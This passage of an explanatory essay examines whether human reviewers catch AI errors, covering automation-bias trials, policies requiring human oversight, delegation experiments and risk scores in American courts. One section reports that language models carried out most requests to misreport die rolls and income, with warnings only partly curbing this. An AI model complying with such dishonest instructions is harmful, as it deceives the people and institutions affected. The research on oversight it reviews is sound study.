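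These were examination questions, many of them from public collections that a model could have seen in training, so they probably favoured CORA more than a real clinic would. But other medical studies had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent with conventional resources only. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

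If the officer is there to answer for the refusal as well as to improve it, an agency would be wrong to remove the officer wherever the model is more accurate. But the agency could no longer defend the review by saying that it reduces errors, unless it had checked.

### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

The physicians relied on CORA much more when they thought its sources supported its answer. When CORA was right and contradicted them, they adopted its answer in 76.9 per cent of cases if they judged at least one cited passage supportive, compared with 34.0 per cent otherwise. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

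These last numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have rated its sources generously. Still, the mechanism Chanda and colleagues offer is plausible. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct. Similarly, a refusal letter in the benefit office could quote the rule on missed appointments accurately. An officer who looked up the rule might feel that the refusal had passed a check, although the rule does not settle whether the woman had a good reason for missing her appointment.

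### Conditions that change reliance

Time pressure makes people less accurate, but it does not clearly make them more likely to accept wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 participants, some had 30 seconds for each problem and others had no time limit. On problems without the assistant, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the advice was right, and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Participants who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent).

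These figures help explain why a manager might cut the time for each file after buying a model. Hurried people using the assistant would have matched unhurried people working alone if the assistant had been right on about 59 per cent of the problems, and most agencies would expect their model to do better than that. The comparison is rough because participants chose how much to use the assistant. It also concerns only the average, and a claimant whose file the model got wrong would be much worse off with a hurried officer using the model than with an unhurried one working alone.

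*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times and corrected a mistaken one 29 times. They abandoned a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. These figures are only descriptive, and the study reports no test of whether chance could explain the differences.

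*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw the advice reduced over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. The order may matter less for average performance. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

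Deciding first also gives the benefit office a record that a tribunal can use, an advantage that none of these scores measures. If the officer records "allow: called next morning" and changes it to "refuse" after reading the model's proposal, the tribunal can ask why. Like any thorough check, deciding first takes up the time the model was meant to save, so the agency might require it only for a random sample of claims.

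Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The two groups were almost equally accurate with correct suggestions, so an agency that tested its officers only on files the model got right would not discover which of them could decide correctly without its help.

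Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants in their third experiment 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the assistant, they rejected 42.3 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. But they still solved only 45.5 per cent of the problems for which the assistant had a wrong answer, whereas they solved 64.2 per cent of the problems they faced without it.

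The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Feedback seems likely to have mattered, since a participant who followed the assistant and was then told "incorrect" learned that it could be wrong. A benefit officer may wait months to hear that a tribunal has overturned a refusal, or may never hear. Payment alone may also leave people overconfident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression occurred even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. An officer who would have set a doubtful file aside for a colleague might instead approve the model's proposal.

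There is less evidence on the effect of having to justify an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. An officer who must give reasons might read the file more carefully to find them, but when a language model has drafted the decision, the officer can copy the reasons from the draft. An experiment would have to compare officers who write their own reasons with officers who sign generated ones and, ideally, with a third group who must defend their reasons aloud to someone who has read the file.

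### From short experiments to years of work

The participants in these experiments weren't making real decisions about benefits or patients. Chanda and colleagues' physicians spent an estimated 20 to 30 minutes on their questions and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. A half-hour experiment can't show whether professionals at work would, on balance, check a model's advice more carefully or less. They might be more careful because they have patients or claimants to think about and a licence or post to lose. But they might also become less careful after reviewing 200 files in a week, particularly if the model's earlier proposals looked sensible.

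The experiments also contained more errors than most agencies would tolerate. The advice was wrong on about half of the problems in Shaw and Nave's experiments and in half of the cases for one group of physicians in Pakistan, compared with 8 per cent of files in the two-reviewer example. People who see a wrong answer every few minutes have a reason to stay alert. An officer who rarely sees one may stop looking, in which case these experiments would overstate the share of errors that officers catch.

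Reviewers can also lose skill after using a model for a long time. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which physicians who had repeatedly deferred to the system became worse at working without it. If the same happened to benefit officers, a review that worked well in the first year could fail in the fifth, even with the same staff and rules. An agency would notice only if it sometimes asked officers to assess files without the model.

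*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised medical studies used fixed written cases. In a consultation, however, a physician is still gathering information. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object more generally that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often don't show when a system is useful to clinicians. A benefit officer might ignore a model's proposed outcome but find its list of dates useful. Another might telephone the woman to ask which hospital her father had been in, which a test with a fixed file would not allow.

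These tests also need a right answer, which a study of benefit officers would have to take from a tribunal or a panel. If an officer overrode the model for a defensible reason that the panel did not share, the study would record that the officer had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### Whether review makes flawed systems acceptable

Governments often accept an automated system on the condition that a person reviews its output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that rely on facial recognition. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the system produces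 a particular output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court.

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore give legislators and the public a false sense of security, and agencies can adopt faulty or controversial systems that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When such a system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the officer who was supposed to catch the error, so the policy puts that officer in Elish's moral crumple zone.

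The newer experiments support the first part of this argument if "reliably" sets a high standard. The physicians who reviewed CORA's answers caught some of its errors, and so did a minority of Shaw and Nave's participants, but neither group caught enough for an agency to treat the remaining risk as small. The second part is a claim about politics, which experiments on reviewers cannot test. A survey of policies shows what governments require, but not whether they would have rejected a system if nobody had promised to review its output. Some would probably have bought it anyway, without any review.

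Defenders of human review can reply that poor results show only that the review was badly designed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

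The result suggests that a fairly simple change to the screen can improve review, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so those models did part of the checking in place of the physician. It would help least where all the models make the same mistake, as six models did on Hoffman's unusual contracts. In those cases, a physician who had learned to trust a green light might look even less closely.

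An agency could also test its own reviewers by mixing files with known errors into their work and reporting how many errors they catch and how many right answers they wrongly change. If the true rates at which reviewers A and B catch errors are 25 and 37.5 per cent, the agency would need to test each of them on a little over 200 known errors to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At the model's natural error rate, each reviewer would have to check more than 2,500 files to see that many errors. Planting errors more densely would be quicker, but it might make reviewers more alert than usual. The agency could more easily measure a whole office, or compare two screen designs, than grade individual reviewers.

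Green's proposal accepts much of this reply. He does not want agencies to abandon human oversight or governments to ban algorithms. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable for the decision and show evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. Green and the defenders of review agree that someone should measure whether it works, but they differ over what an agency may do before it has evidence. Green would not let it use the system, while most of the policies he criticises would, as long as a person gives the final approval.

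Even a perfect review of individual files would miss some faults. If the model's instructions put the burden of proof on claimants, an officer who checks each proposal against those instructions will approve refusals that follow from them. Whoever wrote or approved the instructions can correct this, and Green's procedure would require the agency to defend the instructions in public before it refused any claim.

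## Experiments on delegation, dishonesty and blame

The manager who writes a model's instructions never has to refuse a particular claimant. She can set a general aim, such as paying less to people who miss appointments, and the refusals follow without her opening the claimant's file. Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of delegation in games played for small sums of money, where one participant can hand an unpleasant choice to another person or to a machine.

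Delegation could make people feel less responsible for an outcome, lead them to behave worse, or reduce the blame they get from others. These effects can occur separately. A manager might set a harsh target and feel terrible about it, or feel nothing and still take the full blame when it becomes public. The evidence is strongest that delegation leads people to behave worse, at least when they can instruct a machine without saying exactly what it should do. Delegating to a person shifts blame to that person, but the evidence that delegating to a machine reduces blame is weak and partly contradictory. The evidence on whether delegators feel less responsible is weaker still.

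### Human delegates

Many of these experiments build on the dictator game, in which one participant divides money with a recipient who has no say. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had participants play a repeated version in which they either decided how much to share or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. In such a game, a participant can get a selfish division without asking for one by hiring an agent who shares little, and the agent can regard sharing little as carrying out the participant's wishes.

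Delegation does not always hurt the recipient. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than agents did. Perhaps the most selfish principals wanted to keep control. If so, researchers could learn little about how delegation affects behaviour by comparing people who chose it with those who did not. Assigning delegation at random avoids this problem.

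In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied whether people harmed by a delegated choice accept the delegation as an excuse. In their game, 20 points are divided among four players: A, B and two receivers. The fair division gives each player 5 points, and the unfair one gives A and B 9 each and the receivers 1 each. A can choose the division or delegate the choice to B, who then has to make it. One receiver can give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

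When A chose the unfair division, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose it, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. B chose unfairly 40 per cent of the time, so delegating earned A an expected 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.9 points, compared with 4.7 for choosing the unfair division directly and 4.8 for the fair one. Fifty-six per cent of A players delegated when receivers could punish them, compared with 17 per cent when receivers could not. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish delegators more.

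Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign blame according to how much each player raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Let *α* be the share of A players who choose the unfair division themselves, *δ* the share who delegate, and *β* the share of B players who choose it when A delegates. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair outcome is *α* + *δβ*. It becomes *β* when A delegates and 1 when B chooses the unfair division. A's share of the total increase is (*β* − *α* − *δβ*) / (1 − *α* − *δβ*).

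With the frequencies in the experiment (*α* = 0.17, *δ* = 0.56, *β* = 0.4), this share is only one or two per cent. But about 25 per cent of the points that receivers took from A and B came from A. Receivers may have expected B players to be greedier than they were, or blamed A for giving up the chance to guarantee a fair result. Even so, the measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or on the players' intentions.

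In another version of the game, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair division with probability 0.4. Receivers took 2.98 points from A after an unfair roll and 4.64 when A chose unfairly in person. When A delegated to B, receivers took about as many points from the two of them combined as when A had made the unfair choice alone (5.27 and 5.02). When A delegated to the die, the total fell from 4.99 to 3.66. Most of A's blame therefore moved to a human delegate, but some of it disappeared when the delegate was a die, as in Davies's accountability sinks. A language model is like player B in that it responds to the details of a case, but like the die in that nobody can take anything from it.

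People can also escape some blame by using a delegate who has no real choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a 2011 experiment by Coffman in which a participant could take money from an intermediary, who then had to share whatever was left with a recipient. Participants who took all ten dollars this way were punished less than those who kept ten dollars instead of sharing it, although the recipient got nothing in either case. A manager who allows an officer two minutes for each file is in a similar position, because the officer makes the refusal but the manager has left little chance of any other decision.

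### Three ways of instructing a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty to find out whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Honest reports paid 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

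In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers assigned them at random to one of these conditions:

- **No delegation.** Participants reported the rolls themselves.
- **Rules.** Participants stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Training data.** Participants chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program. One set was honest, one contained occasional cheating, and one reported a six every time.
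- **Goals.** Participants set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they delegated the reporting using rules, 50 per cent using training data and 15 per cent using goals. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did so under each method, and their rates of honesty were almost the same as in the first study. Because participants in the first study were assigned at random, its results cannot come only from dishonest people choosing to delegate.

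The figure for goals partly reflects how Köbis and colleagues defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have seemed honest about 14 per cent of the time. But participants were not just choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated in this condition cheated as much as possible. Köbis and colleagues also got the same main results when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. It is therefore safe to conclude that goals produced much more cheating than rules, but not that only 15 per cent of people are honest when they delegate this way.

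Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by how explicit people had to be. Someone who writes a rule has to state the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details of the cheating to the program. This cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not predicted. These two studies also don't show that delegating to a machine differs from delegating to a person, since nobody delegated to a person. A vague instruction to a human assistant might have had the same effect.

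The benefit office's manager would face a similar choice. If she used rules, she might have to write "refuse even if the claimant was in hospital with a parent" to get certain refusals. Telling the model to "minimise avoidable payments" could produce the same refusals without her ever writing or thinking of that sentence. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A tribunal could read the instruction to the model, but it would have to rely on people's memories of what the manager told her staff.

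### Instructions in ordinary language

Language models allow a direct comparison between human and machine delegates, because people can give both the same written instructions. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a person and for a chatbot on how to report the die rolls. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then carried them out. Neither the people nor GPT-4 were told which kind of agent each instruction was meant for. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted.

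About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. A fourth study repeated the comparison with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax on it would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and raters who read the instructions did not notice it. Köbis and colleagues therefore conclude that requests to cheat were "not always higher" for machines.

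Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, makes a slightly stronger claim in the institute's press release. She says AI can induce people to request behaviour they would not necessarily engage in themselves, "nor potentially request from other humans". The evidence for the first part is strong, but the evidence for the second is mainly the two-point difference in the tax study.

Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. In the die-roll study, people followed requests for full cheating 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 93 per cent of the time. In the tax study, people complied 26 per cent of the time and machines 61 per cent. Delegating to machines can therefore increase cheating even if nobody asks for more of it. About 14 per cent of participants in the die-roll study asked the machine to cheat fully. If 14 out of 100 people made that request,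 human agents would carry out about 6 of the requests and GPT-4 about 13.

Some human agents resisted instructions only in part. When told to declare nothing in the tax study, people and machines were equally likely to declare the full income, at 35 per cent each, but 39 per cent of people declared part of it, compared with 4 per cent of machines. An officer told to refuse everyone who missed an appointment might make a similar compromise, by allowing the most deserving claims and refusing the rest. This would help some claimants, but the manager might never learn that her officers thought the rule unfair.

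The experiments probably overstate how often employees would resist, because the human agents risked only a small bonus and had no employer who could dismiss them. The staff at Schiphol, who did have an employer, shredded the squirrels. The comparison still gives some support to Hartzog and Silbey's view that replacing people with models removes a source of resistance, even if it is an unreliable one.

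Models can also refuse, and Köbis and colleagues tested whether warnings would make them refuse more often. Without a warning, Meta's Llama 3.3 followed 79 per cent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98 per cent. The researchers tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reports of the rolls were dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting them. They put each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

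The explicit ban worked best when placed at the end of the request. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest with every message in either position, but the other three still mostly cheated unless the ban came at the end. All four models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. Even so, a user who wants to cheat will not add the ban, so someone else has to build it into the software and foresee what users will ask for. A benefit agency could forbid its model to write that a claimant gave no explanation when the file contains one, but this would not stop the model from following an instruction to treat every explanation as inadequate.

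People can also get dishonest results by choosing a dishonest agent instead of giving instructions. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past reports of several agents and let them pick one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This resembles the hiring in Hamman and colleagues' experiments. An agency could similarly test several models on old claims and buy the one that refused the most claims, without telling anyone to be strict.

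### What delegators feel

Rahwan attributes the cheating to a "convenient moral distance" between people and their actions. This may be right, but the study did not establish it. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and report that they could not clearly interpret the answers. People may not report such feelings accurately, particularly just after cheating. But without those reports, the explanation depends on participants' behaviour, which could have other causes.

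Participants may have wanted to avoid looking dishonest, for instance. The die rolls appeared on a computer screen, so they could have suspected that the researchers would see every false report. Turning a dial towards profit is less obviously a lie than typing "six" under a picture of a one. A participant who cared only about appearances would have cheated more with the dial, even if using it made them feel no less guilty.

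Other experiments also give little support to the idea that delegators feel less responsible. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people shared responsibility for a selfish or generous choice with either a person or a machine. Their feelings of guilt and responsibility did not differ significantly between the two. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game without punishment, 66 per cent of A players chose the unfair division themselves and only 17 per cent delegated. Apparently few A players wanted to delegate to ease their conscience, although delegating also carried the risk that B would choose fairly and leave A with four points fewer.

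In Köbis and colleagues' studies, people tried the die-roll or tax task themselves and also delegated it to both a person and a machine. Afterwards, 74 per cent said they would rather do it themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated said the same.

### Blame when the delegate is a machine

Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine reduces punishment when something goes wrong. In 2019, 149 participants at a German university each tried to solve ten visual puzzles in five minutes. They then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another person for about half of the participants and an algorithm programmed to make as many errors as people did for the rest. The researchers picked one puzzle at random, and the other participant earned extra money if the answer was correct. That participant could then raise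 or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros.

Participants raised a decision-maker's pay by an average of 12.96 units when the decision-maker had delegated to a machine that gave the wrong answer, compared with 8.53 when the decision-maker's own answer was wrong, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.041). With a human agent, the corresponding figures were 8.26 and 7.29, which did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

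Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. They compare a significant result with an insignificant one, but do not report a test of whether the two differ. Delegating to a machine improved treatment after a failure by 4.43 units, and delegating to a person improved it by 0.97, a difference of 3.46. The published averages and *p*-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 for this difference, and so a *p*-value of about 0.2, which means a difference of this size could easily occur by chance.

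Participants also gave delegators an extra 3.22 units when the machine succeeded, though this difference was not significant either. They may have approved of using the machine, whatever the outcome. Average payments were positive even after failures, so the "punishment" was mostly a smaller reward. Since participants could adjust only the decision-maker's pay, the experiment cannot show whether they shifted blame onto the agent. Feier and colleagues describe their findings as a first indication that needs replication.

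The delegators did not seem to expect any leniency. Fifty-six per cent delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to a person, which is not a significant difference. People were more likely to delegate if they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examined how observers punished people who received advice from an AI or a person and then made a selfish decision themselves. Observers considered these people more responsible when the advice had come from an AI, but did not punish them any differently. Leib and colleagues conclude that punishment depended on what people did and what the advice recommended, not on its source.

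The two experiments may not contradict each other, because they put people in different positions. Feier and colleagues' delegators had given up the choice, and the failure was an honest mistake that earned them nothing. The people in Leib and colleagues' experiment took advice but kept the choice, and they used it selfishly. In the benefit office, the manager who lets a model close claims automatically is more like the delegators, and the officer who approves its proposals is more like the people who took advice. If both findings held there, using a model might reduce the manager's share of the blame but not the officer's. Elish's account of moral crumple zones would predict this pattern, though neither experiment tested it.

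Other research, however, suggests that the officer may be blamed less. Feier and colleagues cite work by Shank and colleagues in which people who monitored an AI received less blame for wrongdoing than people who worked without one. They also cite a finding by Bigman and colleagues that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person. But blame, outrage and punishment need not change together. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, the source of the advice affected observers' judgements of responsibility but not their punishments. A claimant might therefore be less angry to learn that a model had proposed her refusal and still want the same compensation.

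In the blame-shifting games, the person who could punish either knew who had made the choice or judged each possibility separately. The woman with the refusal letter knows only what the letter says. If it carries an officer's name and does not mention the model, she will probably blame the officer, even if she might have been lenient towards someone who had openly relied on a machine. Researchers could test whether using models reduces the blame that agencies face by giving people the same refusal with different accounts of who or what produced it, then asking whether they hold the officer, the manager or the agency responsible.

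## Court and agency records on whether automation reduces discretion

A claimant who blames the officer named on her refusal letter assumes that the officer could have allowed the claim. That depends on how much discretion the agency's software leaves its officers, and researchers disagree about how automation affects discretion.

Some think automation removes discretion, because officials who once weighed each case now pass on whatever the computer proposes. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that much of it moved to the people who designed the software and turned the law into its rules. In their account, officials who had dealt with the public in person came to work through screens, and in some large agencies software eventually handled most cases without them. Others think officials keep their discretion and exercise it by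 overriding the software's recommendations or by choosing what to enter into the system.

Each of these views implies a different pattern in official records. If automation removes discretion, officials should follow nearly every recommendation. If it moves discretion to designers, changing the software's settings should change outcomes for people whose circumstances are the same. If officials keep their discretion, they should override many recommendations, and their overrides should reflect aims that are not built into the software. More than one of these views could be true of the same office.

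The most useful records come from American criminal courts. Many of these courts give judges a risk score for each defendant and keep both the score and the judge's decision, so researchers can see when a decision departs from the score.

### Risk scores in Virginia sentencing

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, the state aimed to keep 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and asked a new sentencing commission to select these nonviolent offenders with a risk score. The version it introduced statewide in July 2002 added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment and previous convictions. If an offender scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the file's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because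 the usual guideline sentence was also acceptable.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges used the score. One of their methods, regression discontinuity, compares offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups are nearly alike except for the ticked box, so the box probably explains any sudden difference in their sentences. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders it covered received an alternative punishment.

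To estimate the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how average outcomes changed after July 2002 for offenders who were eligible for a score and offenders who were not. They subtracted the ineligible group's change from the eligible group's, which removes any change that affected both equally, such as a general move towards harsher sentences. By this measure, reported in their *Online Appendix* (2023), the share of eligible offenders who were locked up rose by 1.0 percentage point from a base of 79 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9, so the true effect could easily have been zero. Reoffending did not fall detectably. Judges seem to have given low scorers shorter sentences and high scorers longer ones without sending fewer people to prison.

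Part of the explanation is that being young raised an offender's score, because young people reoffend more often, whereas judges have long regarded youth as a reason for leniency. The 2019 version estimates that the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders', and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

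Judges departed from the score to give harsher sentences as well as lighter ones. The appendix's estimates compare offenders with the same score and guideline sentence, and allow for differences between judges. They imply that young offenders received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older ones, while Black offenders received sentences about 13 per cent longer than others. These comparisons cannot establish motives, because judges see things that the records omit. Prosecutors also influenced many of the sentences, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas.

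A judge who ignored the score may have lost little useful information, because it predicted reoffending only slightly better than chance. Given a random offender who reoffended and a random one who did not, the score ranked the reoffender as riskier 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more elaborate model that used many more facts about each offender, and its figure was 59 per cent. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

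Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Even a judge who wanted to follow the tool would have had to use discretion, because an "alternative" to prison could be probation or a shorter stay in jail, and because the tool did not specify a sentence for high scorers. The effect on incarceration therefore depends on how adherence is defined. In the appendix's four simulations, the change in the incarceration rate ranges from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 5.

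### A new recommendation for Kentucky's bail judges

Virginia's judges received the score and the recommendation together, so it is impossible to tell from their sentences which of the two influenced them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separated the two effects using records of about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013.

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee telephoned a judge and described the case. The employee could also say whether the defendant's risk score was low, moderate or high. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to get out. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money from anyone at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated.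 Judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the employee, such as "flight risk".

Albright compared defendants covered by the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who were not covered. Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of the covered group without requiring money. After the law took effect, this share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group.

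That estimate may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had perhaps not asked about before. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, when the risk label changed at that line but the recommendation did not, the gap was 6.5 points. The difference of 6.2 points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect, and it is large compared with the 16 per cent of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

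To estimate how often judges had used the labels before the law, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where a defendant's label changed but the recommendation did not. The gap across that line was 9.9 points after the law and about 7.9 before, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright concludes that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

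Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the harm to a judge's reputation from a wrong decision. In the model, *d* is the probability that a defendant stays in jail if the judge requires money, and *m* is the probability that a defendant released without paying misses court or is arrested again. Each outcome harms the judge's reputation, by *c*d for detention and *c*m for misconduct. The judge requires money when *d* × *c*d is less than *m* × *c*m.

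Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 0.5, *m* is 0.2, *c*d is 1 and *c*m is 3. The judge compares 0.5 (0.5 × 1) with 0.6 (0.2 × 3) and requires money. If the judge can now tell a newspaper that state law recommended release, *c*m might fall to 2. The judge would then compare 0.5 with 0.4 (0.2 × 2) and release the same defendant without requiring money, although neither probability has changed.

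New information about the defendant is unlikely to explain the change in judges' decisions, because most judges already knew the risk level and the recommendation followed directly from it. Albright also examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform the judges, but it does not show that fear of blame was the reason. Nobody measured what consequences the judges expected to face. They may have thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes more cautiously that the results are consistent with a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

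Other records make the blame explanation more plausible. In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. Incarceration and sentence lengths still fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" when they wanted to be lenient. In interviews, many judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have.

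Elections provide a more direct test because they change a judge's exposure to criticism but not the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges seeking re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

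The Kentucky results support Bovens and Zouridis's view that discretion moves to whoever sets up the system. The score ran from 0 to 24, and the law recommended leniency for everyone below 14, which covered 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of all defendants without requiring money, and Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched that practice. The same predictions are compatible with either cut-off, so by choosing 14 the state made a judgement about how many people should have to pay for their release. But judges also kept a good deal of discretion. Among defendants for whom the law recommended leniency, the share released without money rose by 15 points, from 31 to 46 per cent, so judges still required money from roughly half of them.

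### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

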